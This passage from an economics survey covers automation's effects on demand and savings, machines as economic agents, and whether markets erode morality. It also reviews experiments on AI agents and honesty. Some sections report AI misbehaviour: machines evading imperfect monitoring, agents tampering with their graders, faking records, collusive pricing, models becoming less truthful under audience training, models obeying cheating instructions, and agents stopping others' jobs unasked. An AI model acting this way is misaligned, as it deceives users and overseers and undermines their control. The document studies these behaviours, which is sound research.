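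In Imas's next example, a larger economy, workers spend 90% of each extra dollar they earn, while owners spend 20%. Workers get 60% of income, so on average people spend 62 cents of each extra dollar. Another 38 of basic spending doesn't depend on income. Output must equal total spending, so output is 38/(1 − 0.62) = 100.

Automation cuts the workers' share to 5%, and average spending out of an extra dollar falls to 23.5 cents. Cheaper goods raise basic spending only to 40, because people already have most of what they want. Output falls to 40/(1 − 0.235), or about 52, so the economy shrinks by almost half even though it could produce more than before. Basic spending would have to double to prevent this.

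This version leaves out investment, so whatever the owners save disappears from demand. Imas therefore adds investment. Keeping output at 100 would now require investing more than half of it, compared with 15% before. If interest rates can't fall far enough to encourage that much investment, output drops to about 37.

Binder's economy has the kind of investment that Imas considers unrealistic. By Binder's estimate, a robot that costs $30,000 could produce $260,000 worth of work a year and pay for itself in about six weeks. At those returns, firms would hardly need low interest rates to invest. But the $260,000 figure holds only if the work still sells at today's human wage, and the work might be worth far less in a world full of idle machines. Binder and Imas can both be right about their own models, because the economy stalls if the owners want only fish and coconuts but keeps growing if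 they also want armies, prestige or a bigger factory than their neighbour's.

Imas himself expects weak demand to slow growth rather than reverse it. For output to shrink, the labour share would have to collapse very far, and history suggests that people keep finding new things to want, from air conditioning to cosmetic surgery. Governments would probably also step in. But he warns that growth figures would be a poor measure of the welfare of people who had lost their income.

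An automated economy could also fail because people save too little. Imas describes *Robots Are Us*, a model by Seth Benzell and colleagues in which young people save out of their wages and the old live on their savings. As software lasts longer, firms need fewer people to write it, and wages fall. Young people then save less, so the economy can't replace its machines. In one simulation, national income rises by 7.8% and then falls to 4.2% below its starting point, while the stock of machines and other physical capital falls by 65%. With a higher savings rate, people end up permanently better off.

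*Growth Automation and the Log Run Share* (2021) suggests that not everyone has to save for labour's share of income to vanish. One of its conditions is that some patient households keep saving, and a few rich people who enjoy getting richer might be enough. *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (2026) distinguishes an economy's technical ability to copy its machines from its ability to keep financing itself. Binder's tables are far more relevant to the technical ability than to the financing.

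Growth might also continue without appearing in GDP. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) notes that factories and energy use could keep expanding even if people's limited wants held back the measured value of output. It adds that if AI systems could own property and decide what to consume, prices would reflect their preferences as well as ours.

### Machines as customers

Korinek (2018), in *Artificially Intelligent Agents in Our Economy*, explores the possibility of growth without human consumers by describing people and machines in the same terms. Economists normally treat people as agents who work and consume, and machines as objects that people buy. Korinek treats both as entities that supply work and use resources to maintain, improve or multiply themselves. A machine can do this without feelings; a computer virus, for example, uses computing power without wanting anything.

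Korinek then asks how many people and machines an economy can support in the long run. If machines aren't very productive, each one takes resources that could have supported people. More productive machines add more than they use, so more machines can support more people. The combination an economy reaches depends on who controls its resources. Machines may start with some, or accumulate them by being more productive or more patient. They could also get resources outside the market, by outwitting people or by force. He concludes that an economy run by and for machines is possible.

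In his model, people lose resources to machines when both need something that can't be reproduced, such as land or some kinds of energy. If machines could make more of everything, their growth wouldn't have to leave people with less. Binder's yearly doubling would bring that scarcity sooner, because after ten years the economy would be about a thousand times larger on the same planet.

Korinek also expects prices to fall faster for the things machines use than for the things people use. A data centre's owner could then see rapid real growth while a family paying rent saw very little.

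Korinek's machines gain resources by outcompeting people, but *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence* (Ely and Szentes, 2024) shows how people could lose out to machines they own and can unplug. Each of the model's machines runs on electricity, and its software determines how it divides its output between copies of itself and goods for people. An efficient machine makes one copy to replace itself and uses the rest of its capacity to produce goods for people. Small errors in copying the software sometimes produce a machine that makes slightly more copies.

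If buyers can read the machines' software perfectly, they pay nothing for machines that copy themselves too much. Firms then have no reason to give those machines much electricity, so the machines die out. If buyers can't tell machines apart, the ones that copy themselves too much get as much electricity as the others and spread, until machines make only machines and human consumption falls to zero. People still own all the electricity, but its price is also zero, so they earn nothing from it. Growth also stops, because the supply of electricity is fixed.

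Ely and Szentes's main result is that almost perfect monitoring fails as well. Suppose buyers can measure how many copies a machine makes to within 10%, with larger errors less likely. They scrap any machine whose measured count is higher than an honest machine's could be.

A machine that makes 5% too many copies of itself gets caught about 12.5% of the time, and 1.05 × 0.875 is less than 1, so its kind disappears. One that makes 1% too many gets caught only 0.5% of the time, and 1.01 × 0.995 is slightly more than 1, so about every 140 generations its kind doubles relative to machines that make the right number. Another small error can then spread the same way.

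The conclusion depends heavily on the model's assumptions. If errors of every size up to 10% were equally likely, buyers would catch the 1% cheat 5% of the time, and cheats like it would die out. Buyers in the model also keep no records, whereas a real company could compare thousands of readings and notice an average excess of 1%. But machines may learn to fool the measurements. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) cites an evaluation at OpenAI in which roughly 1,200 AI agents spent much of their effort trying to understand, fool or tamper with the system that graded them.

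*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) also covers machine activity that people can't verify. In what it calls a "Hollow Economy", AI agents trade, write code and file lawsuits at enormous volume, so measured GDP soars, but the agents' use of resources leaves less for people. The same model has a stable version in which agents produce enough to cover their own costs and greatly increase human consumption.

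Lo and Zhao look for conditions under which selection would favour helpful machines. In their model, some AI systems spend part of their resources on serving people, while others spend everything on copying themselves. Helping people isn't enough for the first group to survive, because if people become richer and support AI in general, the systems that only copy themselves benefit too. But systems that share software and data centres can all fail at once and then need people to restore them. If people restore the helpful ones first, helping works like insurance, because it slows a family of systems' growth in normal years but lets the family survive a disaster.

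That protection fails if people can't tell which systems were helpful, or if AI learns to repair itself. It can also fail because checking takes effort while everyone shares the benefit, so each person would rather leave it to others. Selection may also preserve too little helpfulness for people to survive. But if AI can't restore itself at all, a shrinking human population weakens AI too, and in Lo and Zhao's model this keeps AI from wiping people out.

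## Whether markets wear away the social norms they depend on

Even an economy without human customers would need its traders to keep their agreements. Buyers often pay before they can judge what they have bought, and nobody can write a contract that covers everything. Suing over a late delivery usually costs more than the delivery was worth. So traders must rely on most other people being honest most of the time. If growth depends on that honesty and markets can't produce it, then AI-driven progress can't run free of human social values, because an economy that wore them away would eventually stop growing.

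Suppose a merchant can buy a crate of spices for 100 coins and sell it for 110, but a dishonest seller will fill the crate with sawdust, and she will lose her 100 coins. If a fraction p of sellers are honest, her average profit is 10p − 100(1 − p), which is positive only if p is above 100/110, or about 91%. If she can test each crate before paying, at a cost of 8 coins, her average profit is 10p − 8, so she needs more than 80% of sellers to be honest. If fewer are honest, she stops buying, and the honest sellers lose her business too.

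In 1997, the economists Stephen Knack and Philip Keefer compared 29 market economies. Where the share of people who said that most people can be trusted was ten percentage points higher, annual growth was about 0.8 points higher. That doesn't prove that trust caused the growth, and in the United States output per person more than doubled between 1972 and 2018 even as the share giving that answer fell from 46% to 34%. Perhaps Americans had more trust than their economy needed, or perhaps credit scores and better records replaced that trust.

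### Civilising, destructive or feeble

In *Rival Interpretations of Market Society* (1982), the economist Albert Hirschman sorted more than two centuries of argument about how markets affect morals. He found that people on different sides had hardly ever answered one another.

The usual view in the eighteenth century was that commerce civilises people. Montesquieu wrote that "wherever there is commerce, manners are gentle". Few writers explained how this worked, and the most detailed account Hirschman could find was in Samuel Ricard's 1704 trade manual. Ricard thought a trader learns to be honest and prudent because a scandal would damage his credit. He allowed that the trader might only be keeping up appearances, which would still be enough for his customers.

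The opposite view is that markets destroy the morality they rely on. Fred Hirsch gave it its best-known modern form in *Social Limits to Growth* (1976). Economists had treated basic morality as "a kind of permanent free good", in a phrase that The Daly News (2014) quotes from the book. Hirsch thought it was an inheritance from older, more religious societies, and that people were using it up. As Hirschman summarises him, he had three main reasons:

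- People who learn to put their own advantage first find it harder to cooperate on things everyone needs.
- The officials who manage a market economy have to care about the general interest, and a system built on self-interest gives them no reason to. A bank inspector who thought only of himself would go easy on any bank that might hire him.
- Truthfulness, restraint and a sense of obligation rest partly on religious belief, which the calculating habits of the market weaken.

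Others had made similar arguments before him. Joseph Schumpeter wrote in 1942 that capitalism teaches people to question kings and popes, and that they then question private property. The philosopher Max Horkheimer thought civilised society still depended on the remnants of ideas it could no longer justify.

On the third view, markets are feeble. Some historians of Germany and Italy blamed those countries' troubles on businessmen who deferred to the old aristocracy instead of displacing it. Schumpeter had used this argument during the First World War, blaming imperialism on warlike attitudes left over from before capitalism. The political scientist Louis Hartz thought the opposite, that the United States had suffered from having no feudal past because it lacked the variety of political traditions that Europeans got from theirs.

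Hirschman thought that several of these views could be true of the same society. Markets can use up a society's morals while also renewing them. Commerce gives people practice in trusting strangers, but it also gets them used to calculating what everything is worth to them. A crisis is possible if the second effect outweighs the first for long enough, but anyone predicting one would have to show why it would. Hirschman also pointed to repairs from outside the market, such as factory laws and social security. Karl Polanyi put this kind of reaction at the centre of his history of capitalism.

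This mixed view is more sensible than either extreme, but much harder to test, since almost any evidence fits it. Hirschman suspected that social scientists avoid such conclusions because announcing an inevitable outcome impresses the public more. His most useful observation is that markets renew morals when they fall short of the economist's ideal of perfect competition, because people then get to know and trust each other. Under perfect competition, anonymous traders take the going price, so they never need to haggle, complain or meet twice. If he is right, a market could do less for people's morals as it becomes more efficient.

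### Can an established market do without the old morality?

Max Weber argued in *The Protestant Ethic and the Spirit of Capitalism* (1904–05) that religion had helped to start modern capitalism. Some Protestants treated hard work as a duty to God and luxury as a sin, so they earned a lot, spent little and reinvested the rest. But Weber thought that "victorious capitalism, since it rests on mechanical foundations", no longer needed religion's support. Once a manufacturer's rivals work hard and reinvest, he has to do the same or go bankrupt, whatever his religious beliefs.

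Historians still argue about whether Weber was right about the origins of capitalism. His remark about its later life is convincing for hard work and thrift, because competition quickly punishes people who lack them, even if nobody notices the fault. It is less convincing for honesty, because a dishonest manufacturer may do very well until somebody catches him.

Jürgen Habermas, a German philosopher who began his career as an assistant at Horkheimer's institute, explained in more detail how an economy might run without shared morals. In *The Theory of Communicative Action* (1981) he distinguished two ways of getting people to act together. One is communicative action, in which people talk a decision through and each has to give reasons the others can accept, as when a family decides who will look after a grandmother. It draws on what Habermas called the lifeworld, the shared meanings, norms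 and loyalties that people take for granted.

The other way to coordinate people is through money or official power, which Habermas called steering media. Someone who drinks coffee in Berlin and someone who grows it in Ethiopia don't have to share a religion or an idea of fairness, as long as the price suits them both. A tax office can collect money from people who think the tax is unjust. Habermas called the economy and the state administration "the system", and thought money and power let it coordinate millions of people who agree about very little.

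He probably exaggerated how little agreement the system needs. Workers who want to pressure an employer sometimes do exactly what the rules require, and this "work to rule" can slow a railway almost to a stop. Even a large organisation with a full set of rules depends on a good deal of unwritten cooperation.

Habermas thought the system of markets and bureaucracies relied on the lifeworld in two ways. First, money works only if the law protects property and contracts, and people have to regard that law as broadly legitimate. Second, the system needs people who have grown up with a language, a conscience and some sense of belonging, which money and official orders can't provide. If markets and bureaucracies took over too much of family life, schooling and public debate, he expected people to lose their sense of meaning and their solidarity. He called this takeover the colonisation of the lifeworld.

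Full automation would affect these two kinds of dependence differently. Machines don't need to be raised or schooled, so an economy staffed by them could keep running even if families and schools broke down. It would still need somebody to uphold property law, at least as long as people could challenge it.

### Mice, money and repetition

*Morals and Markets* (Falk and Szech, 2013) tested in the laboratory whether markets change how people behave. Participants chose between receiving money and saving the life of a mouse. The mice were surplus laboratory animals that would otherwise have been killed, and the researchers bought and cared for any that a participant saved.

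Legal Planet's *On our reading list market framing and morality* (2013) describes an experiment in which some participants chose between taking €10 and saving a mouse's life. Others bargained in pairs over how to split €20, and if they agreed, the mouse died. A third group traded in a larger market of seven buyers and nine sellers. Of those who decided alone, 46% took the €10. Of the sellers who bargained in pairs, 72% were willing to accept €10 or less. In the larger market, the price of a mouse's life fell sharply. For goods without moral importance, the setting made little difference.

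Falk's explanation, in the University of Bonn's *Researchers present causal evidence on how markets affect moral values* (2013), is that traders share their guilt with others and can tell themselves that if they don't sell, someone else will, an excuse familiar from the arms trade. But the falling price is weaker evidence than it looks, because prices tend to fall in any market with more sellers than buyers. The sellers who care least about mice undercut the rest, even if nobody's morals have changed.

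There was also a flaw in the comparison. People who decided alone did so once, but the pairs bargained ten times. Bartling, Fehr and Özdemir (2020), in *Does Market Interaction Erode Moral Values?*, separated the effect of the market from the effect of repetition. They replaced the mouse with a donation of 60 Swiss francs for a leprosy patient's operation in India, which the researchers would make unless participants took up to 20 francs for themselves. Nearly everyone in a separate group expected others to see taking the money as wrong. These are the shares of people willing to give up the operation for 10 francs or less:

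| | One round | Ten rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding alone | 41.2% | 69.4% |
| Bargaining in a market | 41.8% | 74.5% |

Comparing the top left of the table with the bottom right reproduces the original result almost exactly, but most of the effect came from repetition. In a single round the market made no difference, and over ten rounds the remaining five-point gap could easily be chance.

Even the effect of repetition depends partly on how the results are counted. The ten-round figures use the lowest price a person accepted in any round, so one lapse in ten rounds is enough to be counted. If each person's typical price is used instead, the shares are about 57% both alone and in the market, which is still higher than in a single round. Behaviour also didn't get steadily worse over the rounds. About 40% of those deciding alone never changed their price, and they were no more selfish than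 people who decided once. The others changed theirs, perhaps because being generous in one round made them feel entitled to take the money in another.

Bartling and colleagues caution that they have not shown markets to be harmless, but their result removes the best-known experimental support for Hirsch's view. It also suggests another danger, that people who face the same temptation every week have more chances to give in, whether they work for a company or a charity.

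In *Competition and moral behavior*, Huber, Dreber and colleagues (2023) had 45 research teams each design an online experiment on whether competition affects moral behaviour, to avoid relying on a single design. They then ran all the experiments with a total of 18,123 participants. One experiment paid people according to how many puzzles they said they had solved, and measured how much they lied. In the competitive version, people also got a bonus for reporting more than a rival. Another experiment offered £10 to the best of 25 people at a dull task, then asked everyone how much of 50p they would give to charity.

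Across all the designs, competition made behaviour slightly worse. The average effect was 0.086 standard deviations, less than half the size researchers usually call small. If you picked one competitor and one non-competitor at random, the competitor would have behaved worse about 52% of the time. The effect falls to 0.066 without the four designs in which more people dropped out of one version than the other.

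The results also varied between designs far more than chance can explain. The published spread suggests that about three in ten designs would show competition improving behaviour, even with unlimited participants. A single experiment's finding that markets corrupt people, or improve them, may therefore mostly reflect its design. All of these experiments also put strangers together online for a few minutes, while Hirsch was writing about effects over generations.

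### A fine for late parents

The economists Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini ran a slower and more natural experiment in 1998 at ten private day-care centres in Haifa, Israel. When parents arrived late, a teacher had to stay with their children. The economists had six of the centres fine parents 10 shekels, then about $3, for each child collected more than ten minutes late. Over the next few weeks, lateness roughly doubled at those centres. It hardly changed at the four centres without a fine.

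The usual explanation is that parents had felt guilty about keeping a teacher waiting, and the fine turned the extra time into something they could buy. *The Continuing Relevance of Fred Hirsch's Insights on Markets and Morality* (2005) treats a closely related idea, "commercialization bias", as fundamental to Hirsch's book. The idea is that supplying something for money can change what it is, as when a favour becomes a service.

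The most worrying result was that parents kept arriving late as often as they had under the fine, even after the centres dropped it in the seventeenth week. The centres no longer collected the money, and parents no longer felt the guilt that had discouraged lateness. The count ended about four weeks later, so nobody knows whether parents eventually returned to their earlier habit of being late less often.

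Gneezy and Rustichini also suggested a less gloomy explanation. Parents may have worried at first that a teacher would do something drastic if they were late too often, then learned from the small fine that nothing worse would happen. A much larger fine would surely have worked. The study shows that a price can displace a norm, particularly when the price is low, but not that prices usually do.

### Fairness to strangers and loyalty to one's own

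Experiments like these take people who have spent their whole lives in market societies and change their situation for an hour. *Markets, Religion, Community Size, and the Evolution of Fairness and Punishment* (Henrich et al., 2010) studied the effects of a lifetime of trading by comparing 15 populations that depend on markets to very different degrees. It measured dependence by the share of calories that people bought instead of growing, gathering or hunting.

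In one of their games, a person gets a sum of money and decides how much to give to an anonymous member of the same community, who cannot refuse it. People gave more in populations that bought more of their food. Hadza foragers in Tanzania, who bought almost none of their food, gave about a quarter of the money on average, while Americans in rural Missouri, who bought all of theirs, gave nearly half. Belonging to a world religion was also associated with larger gifts, though less consistently.

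*Economic and evolutionary hypotheses for cross-population variation in parochialism* cites a study of 57 Ethiopian communities in which market integration went with better treatment of anonymous others. Customary rights tied members to their land, so they could hardly have moved for the sake of trade. This makes it less likely that the link arises because fair-minded people move to where the markets are. Researchers have now tested the link in 24 societies, according to the same review, and it holds after allowing for wealth and education.

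The Hadza share meat widely in their camps, where everyone can see who has some, so it would be wrong to conclude from the game that they are selfish. The game measures how people treat an anonymous person who can't complain, a situation that is rare in a foraging camp and common in a city. Henrich concludes in *Do markets make us fair, trusting* that admirers and critics of markets are both partly right.

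Fairness to strangers and loyalty to one's own group do not always go together. The economists Gustav Agneman and Esther Chevrot-Bianco gave 543 people in 13 Greenlandic villages a chance to break a rule for their own benefit. According to the summary in Marginal Revolution's *The Invisible Hand Increases Trust, Cooperation, and Universal Moral Action* (2022), villagers who took part in the market economy behaved more honestly towards anonymous others than villagers who lived mainly outside it. Those in the market economy also treated everybody alike, while the others behaved better towards people from their own village. Comparing people within the same village rules out differences between villages as an explanation. But people were not assigned to the market at random, and treating everybody alike doesn't have to mean treating neighbours worse.

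Enke (2023), in *Market exposure and human morality*, looked for the same pattern in the folk tales of 943 pre-industrial societies. He counted the ideas related to trade and money in each society's tales and compared this count with how often the tales mentioned universal values, such as justice and tolerance, relative to communal ones, such as family, homeland and obedience. A society that scored one standard deviation higher on markets scored 0.40 standard deviations higher on universal values and 0.41 higher on trust. The link also held between societies less than 100 kilometres apart.

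Counting words is a crude method, because a tale about a greedy merchant who cheats an orphan adds to the count for markets, and one about a betrayed friend may add to the count for trust. Markets explain only about 5% of the variation in universal values. Enke tried to separate cause from effect by using old trade routes and the local variety of natural environments, which encourage trade whatever people believe, but he calls the result tentative. And because his measure compares universal values with communal ones, we can't tell whether people gained universal values or lost communal ones.

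One experiment suggests that markets affect morals differently in poor and rich countries. In *Markets and Morality*, Chen and Reinhart randomly assigned workers in several countries to different kinds of pay. In poor countries, competing for prizes strengthened workers' belief that some acts are wrong whatever the consequences, especially acts against outsiders. In richer countries, it had the opposite effect. Markets may do the most for people's morals when the markets are new, but a single experiment on pay is weak evidence for such a broad claim.

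If the pattern is real, it counts against Hirsch's argument but offers little reassurance to anyone worried about social values. Markets seem to renew the norms that trade between strangers needs, such as keeping a promise to someone you will never see again, but they may do nothing for other norms, such as housing a cousin who has lost his job or staying in a village because your parents are there. Honesty could then last through centuries of economic growth while people lost a kind of loyalty that many of them valued more.

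### When AI agents check the deal

The spice merchant could trade even if fewer sellers were honest, provided checking were cheaper. Suppose an AI agent can test each crate for 1 coin instead of 8. Her average profit is now 10p − 1, so she can trade as long as more than 10% of sellers are honest, compared with 80% before. Cheats would also have less reason to try, since they would never get paid. Reliable and cheap checking therefore makes people act honestly even if their values don't change, which would have satisfied Ricard.

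*An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) describes several ways agents could go further. Employers spend a lot on managers partly because most people would rather not work. Developers could in principle design agents with no wish to avoid work, so nobody would have to watch them for laziness. Agents might also be able to read each other's programs before making a deal, which people can't do.

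Suppose two companies' agents have each promised to deliver goods to the other. If both deliver, each company gains 3. If only one delivers, the company that cheats gains 5 and the other gains nothing. If both cheat, each gains 1. In a single deal between strangers, each does better by cheating, whatever the other does. Now suppose each company programs its agent to deliver if the other agent's program is identical to its own, and to cheat otherwise. Both agents then deliver. A company that used any other program would face an agent that cheats, and would gain at most 1 instead of 3. The computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz worked out this kind of agreement in 2004, and it requires no goodwill, reputation or court.

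Real agents are much harder to read than that. They run on neural networks with hundreds of billions of parameters, and Hadfield and Koh stress that even an agent's developers can't be sure what goals it is pursuing. An identical copy of a network is easy to recognise but may still be hard to predict. A trader would also need proof that the program shown was the one running.

Agreements between AI agents will have gaps too. When something happens that an agreement doesn't cover, companies rely on informal understandings, and people rely on shared norms about what is reasonable. If a flood closes a road, a good supplier phones ahead and a good customer doesn't demand a penalty. Hadfield and Koh ask how to build agents that can apply such norms. Today's agents learn much of what they know about these norms from human writing, so an automated economy might at first depend on inherited morality,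 much as Hirsch thought capitalism did.

Agents also lack most of the institutions that make strangers trustworthy. A person has a legal name, a record and assets that a court can seize. When Hadfield and Koh wrote their survey in 2025, there was no comparable system for agents. They discuss two ways to make somebody answerable for an agent's promises:

- Each agent could be registered to a person or company that is liable for everything it does. But the law rarely holds people responsible for acts they could not foresee or prevent, and owners may not be able to foresee what an agent will do with an instruction as broad as "make $1 million".
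- Agents could become legal persons, as corporations are, with money of their own that a court could take.

Traders would want a record of how each agent had behaved. Records keep people honest when future partners can see them, but an agent might learn to erase or fake its own. It is also hard to decide how long a record should last. A permanent blacklist could shut out an agent for one accident, while records that expired quickly would let cheats start again.

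Agents that could rely on each other might also cooperate at their customers' expense, which competition law tries to stop sellers from doing. Researchers have found that pricing programs can learn to keep prices above the competitive level without anyone telling them to, and there is some evidence that this happened at German petrol stations after 2017.

If engineers and lawmakers solve these problems, the merchant will no longer have to trust a thousand sellers, but she will have to trust whoever runs the testing system, the register of agents and the courts. If those people are corrupt or careless, every crate could be bad at once. Hirsch's point that officials have to care about more than their own advantage applies to them too. Growth would still depend on human honesty, but perhaps only that of a few thousand people, whom governments could select, pay well and watch closely. The rest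 of society could become far less trusting without slowing growth much. That would make the independence claim much more plausible than it has been in any economy so far.

Evidence from small societies suggests that people learn to be fair to strangers partly by trading with them, so they may learn less of it when AI agents do the trading. Hirschman's observation about ideal markets applies here, because agents that compare every offer in a second remove the haggling and repeat visits through which buyers and sellers get to know each other. This is a guess, since no generation has grown up that way, and people also learn fairness at school, in sport and from their families.

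The behavior of the Haifa parents suggests a more specific risk. A tenant who pays rent on time because they would be ashamed not to may stop feeling that shame once an AI agent collects the rent automatically. The landlord won't notice the change while the agents work. If they failed, or people switched them off, the landlord might find that the tenant no longer paid without them.

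## What AI and automation have done to social ties and norms so far

It will take years to find out how tenants behave once an AI agent has paid their rent for a long time. But economists can already measure some effects of earlier machines on families and politics. Since 2025, researchers have also run experiments on how AI affects honesty and cooperation.

### Factories, robots and families

In *When Work Disappears* (2019), David Autor, David Dorn and Gordon Hanson studied how marriage in the United States changed as factory jobs disappeared. They compared local areas between 1990 and 2014, when imports from China hurt some places far more than others because of what their factories made. Where young men lost more factory work, fewer young women married or had children, and a larger share of children grew up poor with a single parent. Import competition in industries that mostly employed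 women did not have these effects.

The study used China's exports to other rich countries to separate cause from coincidence, because those exports didn't depend on how any particular American town was doing. It is therefore good evidence that losing factory work weakened marriage. But these jobs went to foreign competitors, whereas a robot may take some of a factory's jobs while keeping the factory open.

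*Robots, Marriageable Men, Family, and Fertility*, by Massimo Anelli, Osea Giuntella and Luca Stella, found that American areas whose industries installed more robots had more divorce and more unmarried couples living together. The total number of births hardly changed, but fewer were to married parents. The gap between men's and women's incomes also narrowed, mainly because men's incomes fell. Some of the divorces may have been gains for women who could at last afford to leave, so we can't tell from the number of divorces how much of the change people regretted.

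Robots seem to have affected votes too. Anelli, Italo Colantone and Piero Stanig examined elections in 13 western European countries between 1999 and 2015. They measured each voter's exposure to robots by predicting what work that person would probably have done in the labour market before the robots arrived, because robots had already pushed some people out of the jobs most at risk. More exposed people were more likely to vote for the radical right and felt less able to influence politics.

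The effects of robots vary by region. Anna Matysiak and colleagues found in 2023 that robots tended to lower birth rates in European regions with a lot of industry and less educated workers, but may have raised them in some better-educated regions. All this research concerns robots that do physical work such as welding and lifting, and most of the harm came through lost work. AI has caused few layoffs so far, so any effect it has had on social ties has probably come about in other ways.

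### Young people and AI companions

Gallup surveyed more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries, according to 404 Media's *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (2026). A third had used AI as a companion, and 68% had asked it for advice. Those who used it as a friend reported more loneliness.

About 93% of the young people surveyed had at least one strong in-person friendship, and 33% had used an AI companion. Even if all of the 7% without such a friendship had used an AI companion, at least 26% of those surveyed had both, which is nearly four in five users. Most users had therefore not replaced their friends with AI. The survey can't show whether AI made anyone lonelier, because lonely people have more reason to try it, and it provides little information about how much time people spend with their friends.

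Experiments on whether chatbots relieve loneliness have had mixed results. Julian De Freitas and colleagues found that a short conversation with an AI companion eased loneliness about as much as talking to another person. In 2025, researchers from MIT and OpenAI had 981 adults use a chatbot for four weeks. Those who chose to use it most ended up lonelier and socialised less with other people. But the researchers randomly assigned only the type of chatbot and conversation, not how much people used it, so loneliness could have caused the heavy use. Neither experiment lasted long enough to show how growing up confiding in a chatbot affects someone.

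### Small lies that win customers

El and Zou (2025) tested whether training language models to win over an audience would make them less truthful. Their title, *Moloch's Bargain*, refers to Scott Alexander's Moloch, which stands for competition that makes everyone worse off. They had two small models, Qwen and Llama, write sales pitches for real products, campaign statements for real candidates and social media posts about real news. Twenty simulated people, all played by another AI model, chose between two versions of each text. El and Zou then trained the models on the winning versions and, in one of their two methods, also on the audience's reasons.

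The trained models then competed against their untrained selves on 1,024 new items. These are the results for the method that used the audience's reasons:

| Task | Model | Contests won after training | False or misleading before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales | Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections | Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections | Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
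| Social media | Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media | Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

Falsehoods became more common in five of the six rows, although the models had instructions to stay truthful. One sales pitch described a watch case as silicone when the product description didn't mention the material. The paper's best-known figure, a 188.6% rise in disinformation, is for Qwen's social media posts, where the number of false posts rose from about 17 in 1,024 to about 49. The number of false sales pitches from Llama rose by about three or four in 1,024, and its social media posts became more truthful.

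The training clearly changed the models, but they may have won the contests by writing livelier text rather than by lying. It's also doubtful that competition was the cause. Each model competed only with its own drafts during training, so a monopolist that trained its model on customers' choices might get the same result. When El and Zou described the simulated people by age, income and education instead of life stories, misleading sales pitches still became more common, but false election claims, on average, did not.

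Real people also preferred the trained Llama's sales pitches, choosing them in 520 of 925 comparisons, but they couldn't handle the products. A customer who receives a plastic watch case instead of a silicone one can return it and leave a bad review, and in many countries the seller has broken the law. This protection is weaker for campaign promises and social media posts, because voters and readers can't get a refund. The simulation would most closely resemble a market where buyers also use AI agents, because the seller's model would then be writing for an audience much like the one it trained on.

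### Telling a machine to cheat

People may also behave worse when they hand a task to AI. In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025), participants reported ten die rolls that only they could see. They earned one cent for each dot reported, so honest reports would earn 35 cents on average, while claiming ten sixes would earn 60.

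Köbis and colleagues randomly assigned 597 people to report die rolls themselves or to instruct a machine to do it in one of three ways. Of those who reported their own rolls, 95% were honest. About 75% were honest when they wrote a rule for what the machine should report for each roll, about 50% when they chose example data for the machine to learn from, and about 15% when they set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit". The results were almost the same in a second experiment among people who had chosen to delegate.

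Because of the random assignment, this is strong evidence that the way people give instructions affects how much they cheat. Someone who turns a dial towards profit never has to say "report a six". The problem isn't unique to AI, since a manager who tells his staff to hit a target and not to bother him with the details can avoid asking them to cheat in much the same way. When participants wrote instructions in ordinary language, they asked machines to cheat about as often as they asked people. In a similar experiment about paying tax, participants asked machines to cheat only slightly more often than they asked people.

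The bigger difference was that AI models obeyed more often than people did. Human helpers carried out only about 25% to 40% of the instructions to cheat fully, even though they lost money by refusing. AI models carried out about 95% in the die game and 60% in the tax game, where the tax went to the Red Cross. This is one of the few measurements of how often people refuse such instructions, a check on power that Kulveit and colleagues worry about losing as AI replaces soldiers and employees.

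The experiments used older models (GPT-4, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3), and newer ones may refuse more often. Adding an explicit ban on misreporting to the user's instructions reduced cheating the most. General reminders about honesty worked less well, which is a problem because a company can't write a separate ban for every possible fraud. The experiments also involved pennies and no risk of punishment, whereas a business that cheats through software can face a lawsuit, and the software may keep better records than a human accomplice would.

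Other experiments found no such harm. In *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions*, players could hand their decisions to a language model, and their partners were no less generous towards the model when a player had chosen to use it than when it had taken over at random. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* describes a game in which a group loses money unless its members contribute enough in total. Groups succeeded more often when artificial agents played for them. An agent that is committed to contributing can't back out halfway through or punish the others for a slow start.

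### When everyone has their own agent

Even honest AI agents can serve a group badly. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) compared giving each user a separate AI agent with giving everyone one shared agent, using four simulated settings in which people's requests compete for a scarce resource. In one setting, 4 to 16 researchers share an overnight computing budget that can't cover all their jobs, some of which matter much more than others.

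With Claude Opus 5, one shared agent achieved 64% of the best possible result for the researchers as a group, while separate agents that could message one another achieved 30%. In larger teams, many agents never did anything. The share of Claude Sonnet 5 agents that took any action fell from 66% in teams of four to 10% in teams of sixteen. The agents from OpenAI and Alibaba instead often stopped or shrank other users' jobs without asking. The group usually scored higher in rounds with this kind of interference.

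In another simulation, agents for 17 to 52 patients tried to get urgent appointments at a clinic that was already full. The shared agent usually did better here too. But separate Opus 5 agents succeeded in 95% of cases when Paliskara and colleagues told each one to insist on a visit that day, act on whatever it heard about any patient and book before ending the call. The shared agent succeeded in 84% of cases without those instructions. In a third setting, agents arranging group meals and trips often placed the order before reading a message that would have changed it. Blocking the order until they had read their messages fixed many of the failures.

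Only the setup varied, so these experiments show that it caused the worse results inside the simulations. They don't show that people should share one agent, since a patient might reasonably not want the same agent to act for her and for the person who needs her slot. The experiments also had no human team for comparison, and people don't always manage a shared budget well either. The agents had no prices to guide them. In a market, the researcher with the most valuable job could have paid the others to wait, if she had the money.

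Seb Krier's plan to let AI agents bargain over noise, traffic and pollution would need rules or someone in charge, just as neighbours bargaining for themselves would. Ten thousand neighbours could each have a loyal agent and still reach no agreement if most of the agents waited for someone else to start.

### Fewer questions between strangers

Programmers who got stuck used to post a question on the website Stack Overflow and wait for a stranger to answer. Monthly questions there peaked at around 200,000 in 2014. They had already fallen by about half when OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and by the end of 2025 the site received only a few thousand a month.

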